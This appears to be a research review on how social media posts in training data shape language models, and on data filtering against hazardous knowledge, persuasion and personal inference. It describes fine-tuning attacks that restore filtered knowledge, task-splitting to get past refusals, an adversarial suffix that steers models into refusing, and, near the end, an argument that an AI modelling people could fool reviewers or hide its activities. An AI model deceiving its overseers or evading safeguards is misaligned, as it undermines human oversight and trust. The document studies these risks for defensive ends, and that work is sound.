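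Xing and colleagues also tested length and popularity separately. Choosing tweets by popularity alone lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points, while choosing them by length alone lowered it by 10.0. For harmful requests, length mattered far more than popularity. Likes can help train a model to write appealing text, but here the most-liked tweets did the most damage to reasoning. That result seems at odds with Dolma's use of votes to select Reddit comments, though Dolma's threshold was far lower and its comments were much longer.

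The experiment is weak evidence about pretraining corpora in which posts are a small part. When popular tweets made up a fifth of the mixture, Llama scored 71.2 on reasoning, almost the same as with none. The damage also depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. With a rate one tenth as large, the difference in long-document scores between the two sets of tweets shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. At the original rate, the damage was hard to undo, and Llama was still 17.3 points below its original reasoning score after retuning on 50,000 instruction examples.

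Xing and colleagues did not test persuasion or the inference of personal facts. A model that skips its reasoning might get worse at combining several clues about a person, even if training on tweets taught it more about how people write.

### Narcissism and psychopathy

Llama's narcissism score was 33.5 with no tweets, 21.9 with the unpopular tweets and 47 with the popular ones. Nearly half of the gap between the popular and unpopular tweets is therefore there because the unpopular tweets lowered the score.

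The psychopathy scores are stranger still:

| Model | No tweets | Long, unpopular tweets | Short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

About half of the rise in Llama's score came from the supposedly harmless tweets. The score also did not climb steadily with the share of popular tweets. It was 29.4 when they made up half of the mixture and 74.1 when they made up four fifths. No other model showed anything similar, and Qwen3's score fell sharply with either set of tweets.

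These scores come from a multiple-choice questionnaire in which the model picks what it would do in various situations. Xing and colleagues defend it as a test of decisions rather than self-descriptions, but choosing a callous option on a questionnaire is weak evidence of how a model would treat a user over a long conversation. The popular tweets were also angrier and more negative than the unpopular ones, so Llama may only have picked up their tone. The retuning makes the scores harder to interpret too, because its 5,000 short examples may have restored some of the models' original behaviors better than others.

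### Reddit posts and truthfulness

*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline after training on Reddit, though it is mainly about Moltbook, a site resembling Reddit where AI agents write the posts. The researchers fine-tuned some copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 232,000 Moltbook posts and, for comparison, others on the same number of Reddit posts. On a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, the original model scored 36.6%, the Reddit versions about 21%, and the Moltbook versions between 19% and 23%.

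The researchers also had another model rate the answers to questions designed to reveal harmful attitudes. The original model scored 93 out of 100, and the Reddit versions scored 92.5, 75 and 87, in order from lightest to heaviest training. The score of 75 has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the pattern is unclear.

In Brach and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on human posts harmed truthfulness about as much as fine-tuning on posts by AI agents. They suggest that this loss is a general effect of fine-tuning on social media. That conclusion is less certain, because they had no version trained on news or books, and ordinary web text damaged Llama's reasoning in the tweet experiment.

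### Political leaning

Posts contain opinions as well as a style of writing. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether models absorb those opinions. They further trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, an older model that predicts missing words, on six collections of similar size. Reddit and news sources each supplied a left-leaning, a central and a right-leaning collection. The models then responded to 62 statements from the Political Compass, a quiz that scores people from −10 to 10 on both a social and an economic scale.

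The models generally moved towards the politics of their training text. The largest shift came when RoBERTa was trained on left-leaning Reddit posts and moved from 2.97 on the conservative side of the social scale to 3.03 on the liberal side. On average, Reddit moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. News had the larger effect on the economic score, moving it by 0.90 points, compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Feng and colleagues speculate that people argue about culture on social media, while newspapers report more on the economy. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

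A model can lean politically to one side even if its training data has no dedicated Reddit source. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples of the text used to train three families of open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from 1.7 to 6.3. The ratio was 1.77 in Olmo 3's main pretraining data, which has no dedicated Reddit source, and highest in a post-training dataset.

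Across eight policy issues, the models' stances had a correlation of 0.88 with those in the training data. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation can't show that the training data caused the models' views. Ceron and colleagues found the match in most models even before post-training, but *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares three models before and after post-training, attributes their partisan lean mainly to post-training. Both could be partly right, because the first study matches stances on particular issues and the second places models on an ideological scale built from American survey data.

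Training on encyclopedia text can also change which users' political views a model adopts. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. In debates, the original model and the Wikipedia version more readily adopted the views of left-wing users, while the Grokipedia version favoured right-wing users. A developer who drops social network data because of its politics would still have to check the rest of the training data for political slant.

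### Recognising abuse

Feng and colleagues trained their RoBERTa models to detect hate speech and found that the effect of earlier training on social network posts depended on the posts' political leaning. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit had an F1 score of 81.8, compared with 81.2 for the original model and 80.2 for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit. The left-leaning version was better at detecting hate speech against Black people, and the right-leaning version was better at detecting hate speech against white people. Both did worse than the original on a misinformation detection test.

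These small gains may understate what models can learn from posts, because Feng and colleagues had removed hateful posts from the training text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of clean web text, to which they deliberately added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from none to 25%, with two training runs at each level. As the share rose, the models became steadily better at detecting toxic language. Longpre and colleagues had found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at identifying it.

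The 4chan models also wrote more toxic text, as one would expect, but surprisingly, their toxicity was easier to correct. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was, on a scale from 0 to 100, after different corrections.

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
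| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on few examples of toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so steering against toxicity disturbs those ideas too. Training on more examples gives toxicity a more distinct direction. They demonstrated this in a tiny artificial model, and probes for toxicity were also slightly more accurate in the OLMo model trained on 4chan.

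Weak steering barely affected how well the 4chan model predicted ordinary text. Strong steering cut its toxicity to 2.6 but made those predictions clearly worse. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though they were still less toxic than the steered model trained only on clean text. The experiment included no model trained with added posts from a polite forum, so some of the benefit could come from informal language in general. It does show that removing offensive posts from pretraining can make a model's behaviour harder to fix later.

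### Informal language and ordinary life

The most predictable benefit of training on posts is familiarity with informal writing. In Soni and colleagues' experiment, further training on Facebook and Twitter posts cut GPT-2's perplexity on such posts by more than half. Models should get better at dialects too, since people write in dialect to their friends far more than newspapers print it. Posts may also help a model recognise distress, which someone might express as "can't do this anymore" rather than in the language of a medical leaflet. The experiment didn't measure dialect or distress recognition, so the size of those benefits is a guess.

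Personal websites could supply some of the same material, but developers' filters remove some people's pages more often than others'. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with a page describing their owner. They applied ten filters that developers use to select good-quality or English text, and looked at whose pages each one removed.

One filter gives higher scores to text that resembles Wikipedia. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, they lost about 20% of the pages by people who called themselves home inspectors, dental assistants or "momma". Another filter gives higher scores to pages like those that Reddit users link to. Its lowest-scoring tenth included 31% of home inspectors' pages, and its highest-scoring tenth included 43% of game developers' pages.

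Pages by people in less prestigious jobs tended to score lower on these quality filters, although the relationship was weak. Nearly all the filters kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages. For example, a widely used set of rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'.

Language filters had a geographical bias. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as an English page from Northern Europe. Some of the rejected pages mixed languages, and others were in English but contained local names that the filter misclassified as another language.

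Lucy and colleagues studied websites and did not train models on the filtered text, so they can't say how much knowledge a model would lose. But a developer who replaces social network posts with filtered web pages may end up with less writing by home inspectors and by people who switch between English and Chinese.

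## Can filtering training data remove an ability?

Most of the evidence on filtering concerns hazardous biology and chemistry, because developers worry that a model could help someone make a weapon. Filtering can make a model much worse at a scientific subject while barely affecting its other abilities. But someone who has the filtered text and a little money can often restore the ability by training the model on that text.

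Many developers already filter their pretraining data for safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information. Filtering to control capabilities is more ambitious, because it is meant to limit what a model can do.

### Filtering, unlearning and refusal

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the knowledge in the model. Unlearning is further training meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. Filtering removes text about a subject before pretraining, so the model never learns that subject properly.

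The difference matters most for models whose weights are public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen what users ask and what the model answers. Someone who downloads the weights can skip the screening and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. The developer can't recall the copy. Unlearning doesn't help much, since a few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually bring the knowledge back. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason that releasing a model's weights is safe.

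### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter worked in three steps:

1. A Llama model read 15,231 scientific papers on these subjects and listed their technical terms. The researchers kept 6,178 terms that were much less common in ordinary biology papers.
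2. A program searched every document for the terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining data, stayed in.
3. A classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the remaining 8% and decided which to remove. A stricter version of the filter skipped this step and removed them all.

In the last phase of training, which used more scientific text, the keyword list alone removed 9.4% of documents, and adding the classifier cut this to 5.0%. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

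The target test, WMDP-Bio, has multiple-choice questions about the same subjects. Many could be answered without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, and three other models could all answer 405 of the questions from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

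| Filter | Target test, options together | Target test, options separate | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering reduced the model's accuracy to chance when the answer options were presented separately, but removed only a little over 40% of its advantage over chance when they were presented together. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, which a model can develop without learning any biology. Scores on general tests hardly changed, and differences of about a point could be noise.

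Anthropic ran a similar experiment on knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small classifier to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They replaced the removed documents with harmless ones so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the model's lead over random guessing. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge didn't fall significantly. The researchers don't report the share of text removed or the model's exact size, and they didn't test whether later training would restore the knowledge.

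They also found that a classifier can do well in testing and still make a bad filter. Their most accurate classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written set of rules. When they used it to double-check the small classifier's choices, the filtered model did slightly *better* on hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect this happened because they had tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model, which differ from real web pages.

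### Removing tokens instead of documents

A web page about growing vegetables indoors might include one sentence about food poisoning. A filter that works on whole documents has to either keep that sentence or remove the entire page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed only the unwanted tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous abilities, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have measurable ones.

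To label the tokens, Rathi and Radford looked inside an existing Google model for features that respond to medical text. They used these features to label a sample of documents, trained a small classifier on the labels, and ran it over the whole corpus. In one version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder. In another, they left the medical tokens in the text but didn't train the model to predict them.

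They measured the effect by asking how little computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest model size, it would need about a thirtieth of the computation to match the model trained with document filtering, and less than a 7,000th to match the one trained with placeholders. The second figure sounds more dramatic than it is, because prediction improves so slowly with added computation that a moderate gap in prediction can correspond to an enormous gap in computation. Still, the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, while losing a little on biology and nothing noticeable on other subjects.

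The models with placeholders were also easier to control. After training to refuse medical questions, they refused about twice as many as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

That seems at odds with the 4chan experiment, in which leaving out toxic posts made a model's toxicity harder to correct. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not on propensities such as rudeness, which require no particular facts. The review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering out a whole field of science can produce a lasting safeguard, but filtering out toxicity or a niche scientific topic does not.

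### Does filtering still work on larger models?

So far, filtering has had a larger effect on larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found this in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, after removing text on subjects such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They suggest that a small model mostly picks up how language works in general, which it can learn from any text, while a larger model also learns the subject itself, which requires the removed documents.

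The same pattern appears in protein models, which train on sequences of amino acids instead of words. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed all viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models' predictions about mutations matched laboratory results. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, filtering did not change the improvement. However, most of the loss at the largest size came from a single family of viruses, so the filter worked much less evenly than the average suggests.

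The largest of these models has about seven billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably far larger. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

### Training the ability back in

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning their own models on the kind of papers the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid the post-training protections. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

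A filter that holds for 305 million tokens of further training is a weak defence against a deliberate attack. That is less than 0.06% of the model's pretraining data, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing time. Restoring their own largest protein model cost no more than about $80. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computation is cheap but argue that good data may not be. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous text would be harder to collect. How long a filter holds therefore depends heavily on how easily an attacker can get the missing text.

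Other studies differ widely on how much text it takes to restore filtered knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology articles from Wikipedia and trained a 254-million-parameter model on the rest. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 85 million tokens of biology text, or 92 million if the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model that had gone through unlearning needed only 13 million. But in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a one-billion-parameter model trained on data without medical documents caught up after only 0.1 million tokens.

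Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it could predict medical journal articles as well as an unfiltered model that had trained on educational web pages. Brief training on journal articles teaches a model how such articles are written, so it could match the unfiltered model without learning much medicine. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on Wikipedia, so their model had already learned the style and had to learn the biology to recover.

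Filtering's advantage over unlearning also depends on the filtering method. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, while undoing filtering with placeholders took 13 times as many.

Glarou and Jaggi tried to make filtering last longer. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. That is still only about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on. The method also somewhat damaged the model's knowledge of biology.

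### What gets past the filter

A filter that catches nearly everything can still miss a great deal of text. Suppose a developer has a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 5% of it is on the target subject, and the filter catches 95% of that:

15 trillion × 0.05 = 750 billion target tokens

750 billion × 0.05 = 37.5 billion target tokens missed

The missed text is nearly half the size of Dolma's Reddit subset and more than 120 times the amount that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. The second comparison is loose, because text scattered through pretraining probably teaches a model less about the subject than the same text concentrated at the end. But to get the missed text below a billion tokens, the filter would have to catch about 99.87% of the target text.

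Experiments confirm that filtering works less well when it misses some of the targeted text. Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. Leaving in even a small share of the Spanish stories made filtering much less effective. Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data, so their filter could remove nothing from the other half. The filtered model then predicted text on the targeted subjects as well as an unfiltered model did after 85% of its training.

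A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by setting the filter to remove anything remotely suspicious. Rathi and Radford found that this can work well if the model is large enough, but removing so much text also made the models worse at everything else.

Developers can instead keep the target text but confine most of what the model learns from it to a module they can delete, as in *FlexOlmo*. When Roland and colleagues gave each sensitive subject its own small module, deleting the module worked about as well as filtering. When half the labels were missing, deletion worked much better than filtering (60% instead of 85%), probably because once a module specialises in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

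Neither approach helps much when the model can learn the subject from related ones. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model trained without biology articles knew more biology than the one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Articles on the other three subjects evidently teach some biology, but removing them also removes useful knowledge. Models can also learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, which learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English web pages.

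### Supplying the missing text

Even a perfect filter on training data doesn't stop a model from using text it reads later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract a question was based on, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model. A model that can search the web might find such a paper by itself.

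Circuit breaking, one of the post-training methods, did prevent this. It scrambles a model's activations when the model reads about the target subject, so it complements filtering. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find dangerous information with a search tool doesn't need the model to find it, so the model adds less. The model could still explain a paper that the person would not have understood. Search can therefore undo some of the effect of filtering, which can even be useful for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. The developer could filter a subject out of the training data, then give trusted researchers a version connected to a database of the missing papers.

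## Would filtering work for persuasion and personal inference?

Filtering biology out of a model's training data greatly reduces the model's knowledge of biology. Nobody has filtered out social network data and then measured persuasion or attribute inference. The current evidence for and against filtering comes from the biology results and from experiments that added posts to a model's training.

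### Reasons to try it

Social network posts are easier to find in training data than text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues needed thousands of technical terms and a trained classifier to find the latter, but an archive of Reddit posts is a separate file that a developer can leave out. To remove posts from general web text, the developer could block the main platforms' web addresses and use a classifier like Wettig and colleagues' to find comment sections on other sites. Removing posts also seems to do little harm to ordinary benchmark scores, since Ai2 found no consistent gain from adding Reddit.

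Author names and vote counts are even easier to remove, because deleting them doesn't change the text of the posts. Dolma already omits both, so removing them would mostly affect companies such as Meta and X, which hold the complete records.

Soni and colleagues argue that models instead need more information about authors to understand language properly. For example, "I'm dead" usually means "that's funny" when a teenager writes it, but "I'm in trouble" when the writer has just been caught stealing from their employer. The best reply is that a model can get this context during use, from the person's other messages. When the same group tested Llama on blogs, letting it read a person's posts together helped much more than training it on text grouped by author.

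Filtering is most attractive for models with public weights, because few other safeguards on them last long. But someone might restore the ability by fine-tuning a filtered model on social media posts, which are among the easiest texts to collect. The filtered biology models withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, which is less than 0.4% of the Reddit text in Dolma, a dataset that is free to download. A defender of filtering can fairly answer that most people who download a model never retrain it, so the filter would still limit what they can do. That answer holds only if filtering weakens the ability in the first place.

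### Reasons to expect little

Knowledge of people is harder to filter out than precise scientific knowledge because nearly all human writing contains some. Driving guides, for example, also describe the "hook turn" from which GPT-4 inferred that a writer was in Melbourne. By Wettig and colleagues' figures, filtering out comments, forums and personal blogs would remove nearly a third of a developer's web text, and the model could still learn about people from novels and newspapers.

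Filtering could still be useful if it removed only part of an ability. For example, stopping a model from narrowing a location down to a neighbourhood would matter to someone hiding from a violent ex-partner. Such a partial effect is plausible, but no experiment has tested for it.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers also can't weaken a model's general reasoning to protect privacy without making the model less useful. Filtering would have to remove the knowledge that the reasoning depends on.

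Persuasion looks even harder to filter out, because in the large political experiments it depended mostly on facts and post-training, and personalisation added little. Fraud and emotional manipulation probably depend more on knowing how particular people talk and what they fear, so filtering posts might have more effect there. This is a guess, because researchers have hardly measured these abilities. Even if it is right, a fraudster could still give the model the victim's own messages.

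The same problem arises with personal inference, because a model can read the target's posts when it is used. Lermen and colleagues identified people this way using existing models without special training. Filtered biology models likewise did well once they could read the right abstract.

But the abstract contained the answer to the question, while attribute inference by definition concerns facts that the text doesn't state. To infer someone's job from posts about late shifts and sore feet, a model still needs knowledge of which jobs involve them. If filtering removed that knowledge, having the posts would help less. Web search could fill some of the gap, since an agent can look up which cities have hook turns, but it's harder to look up what someone's punctuation suggests about their age.

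### Five ways to filter posts

Developers have options other than keeping all social network data or removing all of it. The table compares five approaches. An asterisk marks an inference from related results rather than a measurement.

| What the developer does | Ability it might limit | Evidence | Cost | How someone could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops whole platforms | Inference from local and informal clues* | No test of persuasion or inference; adding Reddit brought no consistent benchmark gains | Worse understanding of informal writing* | Train the model further on public posts* |
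| Drops selected communities, such as r/ChangeMyView and city forums | Answering a stated view*; guessing exact locations* | No direct test | Small if the communities are few* | Train it further on the missing communities* |
| Removes author linkage | Re-identification*; profiling* | Models trained on labelled authors match authors well; linkage barely improved guesses of age and occupation | Less context about authors; probably small for most uses* | Regroup posts by username, or give the model one person's posts together |
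| Removes engagement signals | Writing that attracts likes and clicks* | Training on likes improved predictions of popularity; training on clicks improved real ads | Loss of a cheap way to select good posts | Collect public like counts, or test messages on people |
| Keeps posts out of post-training | Persuasion, slightly* | Fine-tuning on winning Reddit comments did not help GPT-4o; training on arguments from elsewhere helped a small model | Loss of some natural questions and answers* | Train on experimental arguments or with a simulated listener |

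Removing the information that links posts by the same author seems to offer the best trade-off, particularly for a platform that has years of posts under each username. But the evidence comes from models trained specifically to match authors, and Lermen and colleagues matched accounts without such training. Removing the links might keep a platform's model from becoming unusually good at re-identification, but it might not make an ordinary model any worse at it.

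Developers can easily drop selected communities from the training data, but it's hard to know which ones to choose. r/ChangeMyView is an obvious choice for persuasion. No community is as obvious a choice for personal inference, because people reveal their jobs and home towns while discussing recipes or football. The missing data is also easy to replace, because the posts are public.

Engagement signals can influence a model even if the numbers never appear in its training text. Dolma, for example, excludes comments below a minimum score. Removing that influence completely would mean keeping comments that nobody liked, including a lot of spam and abuse unless other filters caught it.

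Keeping social network posts out of post-training is the easiest change to make, but it would probably do the least to stop a determined developer, who has other ways to train a persuasive model.

### Should an AI model people at all?

The idea of keeping an AI from learning about people is older than today's chatbots. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged researchers to work more on safe, highly capable AI that doesn't rely on "human models", meaning models of what people approve of or how they think and behave.

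One of their arguments concerns checking an AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and the designs look good to the people reviewing them. If the AI knows a lot about transit and little about people, a good-looking design is probably good. If it also knows what impresses reviewers, it may have found a bad design that looks good. Assuming that every good design looks good, the probability that a good-looking design really is good is:

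P(good | looks good) = P(good) / [P(good) + P(bad) × P(looks good | bad)]

Suppose half the designs are good, and all the good ones look good. If 10% of the bad ones also look good, the probability that a good-looking design is good is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If the AI's knowledge of people makes 60% of its bad designs look good, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 63%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of understanding.

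They also warn about manipulation. An AI with a good psychological model of people can predict what they will overlook and how they will react, which would help it hide its activities or deceive them. Two stranger worries are that a bug might reverse a goal that refers to human preferences, and that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

Garrabrant later debated the idea with Rohin Shah of DeepMind in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). Garrabrant's main concern was that someone inspecting an AI's internals might be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but not honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. He was less worried that an AI would suddenly slip from understanding people into manipulating them.

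Shah agreed that oversight gets harder when a task is close to manipulation, but doubted that AI could succeed while modelling people very little. When people supervise how an AI reasons, and not only its results, the AI learns about them from their feedback. Keeping an AI from modelling people could mean giving up some of the oversight meant to keep it safe. Shah preferred to steer AI towards work such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Garrabrant thought there was a moderate chance that AI that doesn't model people would be significantly easier to make safe, and that this approach was much more neglected than work on oversight.

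An AI that knows little about people may also serve them badly. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that it is hard to tell such a system what to do, because even a transit design depends on how people travel. A chatbot's users would feel the loss more directly, because some of the inferences that threaten their privacy also help it look after them. If it can't tell a child from an adult, or a frightened patient from a medical student, it will sometimes give the wrong answer to both.

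The argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* is also a poor fit for filtering posts. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model humans either very well or not at all, depending on whether modelling them is a good idea. A language model trained on books and newspapers but not Reddit still models people, perhaps a little less accurately. Their own example of an AI less likely to develop human models is a different kind of AI, trained in a computer-generated virtual world instead of on human text and video. A reader of the debate proposed something in between, an AI that understands people only as well as a five-year-old does but has no such limit on physical tasks, though it's hard to see what selection of ordinary text would produce that.

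### Rewriting posts so that they reveal less

People can change the text they give a model instead of changing the model. The simplest tools mask names, places and dates. Newer ones use language models to rewrite the text. Staab and colleagues use one model's predictions of facts about the writer to guide a rewrite that reveals less about them.

*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several anonymization methods, including the team's own IntentAnony, which is designed to keep the personal details that matter to the point of the post. If someone asks for advice on a divorce, for example, the rewrite should keep the divorce but can drop the name of the town. The table shows how often a strong language model guessed the writer's attributes from Reddit-style text, and how much of the text's usefulness remained.

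| Rewriting method | Correct guesses | Usefulness (1 = original) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 1.00 |
| Commercial masking tool (Azure) | 41.1% | 0.83 |
| Paraphrasing (DIPPER) | 61.4% | 0.63 |
| Staab and colleagues' anonymiser | 36.5% | 0.79 |
| RUPTA, which aims to preserve usefulness | 41.7% | 0.84 |
| IntentAnony | 35.3% | 0.92 |

Paraphrasing barely helped, because a nurse's story still reveals the writer's job after it is reworded. The best methods cut correct guesses by almost half, but their success varied a lot by attribute. With IntentAnony, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 9.8% for location and from 57.4% to 20.4% for occupation, but only from 89.0% to 73.2% for gender, and it didn't fall for income. On SynthPAI, the collection of comments by invented people, Staab and colleagues' anonymiser protected privacy better than IntentAnony (33.4% against 41.0%, where lower is better) but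 scored lower for usefulness. The usefulness score is partly based on how much of the original wording survives, so it favours light editing.

Yan and colleagues combine rewriting with a trick that makes a model refuse to answer. The rewriting part, TRACE, finds the words that a model pays most attention to when guessing an attribute. It also asks the model to explain its guess step by step, then uses both to decide what to change. The other part, RPS, adds a short string of text to the end of the post. To find a string that works, it searches for a high value of:

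J(s) = log p("I") + β × log p(refusal word | "I")

Here *s* is the string. The first term measures how likely the model is to begin its answer with "I", and the second measures how likely it is to continue with a word such as "cannot". The number β sets the weight of the second term. The program swaps random tokens in the string and keeps the changes that raise the score. Some models, such as Qwen, tend to answer anyway, so another version of the method pushes them towards a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman.

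On open models, TRACE and RPS together cut the accuracy of the guesses from about 50% to below 5%. Random guessing would get gender right about half the time, so a score below 5% must mean that the model mostly refused or was misled, not that the clues were gone. Someone who noticed the odd string at the end of a post could delete it and ask again. RPS also needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its next tokens, so the researchers could use only the rewriting on closed commercial models.

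All these methods work only if people use them before they post, so they can't protect old posts that have already been copied into archives. The tests also don't show how well the methods would protect someone with ten years of comments, where small clues in separate posts can add up.

### Limiting access, refusals and monitoring

A platform can also make its posts harder to collect in bulk. Lermen and colleagues note that the only generally effective way to protect supposedly anonymous databases has been not to release them, and think online posts may need similar reconsideration. They add that these posts are what make online communities valuable.

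Limits on bulk access should make mass profiling harder. An attacker who wants to compare one profile with 89,000 forum accounts first has to obtain the data from those accounts. The limits would protect a single targeted person much less, because anyone can open that person's posts in a browser. Reddit plans to close its free data interface, but this will not remove the archives that people have already copied. No study has measured how much such limits reduce profiling.

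Refusal training is a weak defence against attribute inference because the requests look harmless. Yan and colleagues observe that these requests don't trigger refusals the way a question about making a bomb does. A user may have good reasons to ask where a writer comes from or how old they seem. Alizadeh and colleagues likewise found that neither of their two models refused to look up strangers' accounts on X.

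When safeguards do get in the way, an attacker can split the job into innocent-looking tasks. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which Li identified 6 of 24 scientists from interviews by having a model do one small task at a time, such as searching for published papers that matched a project. Using the same interviews, Lermen and colleagues identified about 50% more scientists without splitting up the task. Their model gave no name for 22 of 33 scientists, but that count includes both refusals and cases where it found no convincing match, so it doesn't show how often refusal training protected anyone.

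Monitoring is more likely to work against attacks on many people, because a company can look for patterns across requests. A single question about a writer's age or a single campaign speech is normal, but ten thousand profiles from one account in a day would stand out, as would a network of fake voters. However, an attacker can spread the work over many accounts, and the developer can't monitor an attacker who runs a downloaded model.

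### What developers and regulators require

The European Union has the most detailed rules on manipulation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers must meet these duties whether or not they sign the code. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they expected the rules on severe risks to cover only 5 to 15 companies.

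CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess four risks under the code. One is harmful manipulation, which the code describes as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This covers attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Attribute inference is not listed separately, but it could fall under personalised targeting. The code also lists privacy among the examples developers should draw on when they look for other risks.

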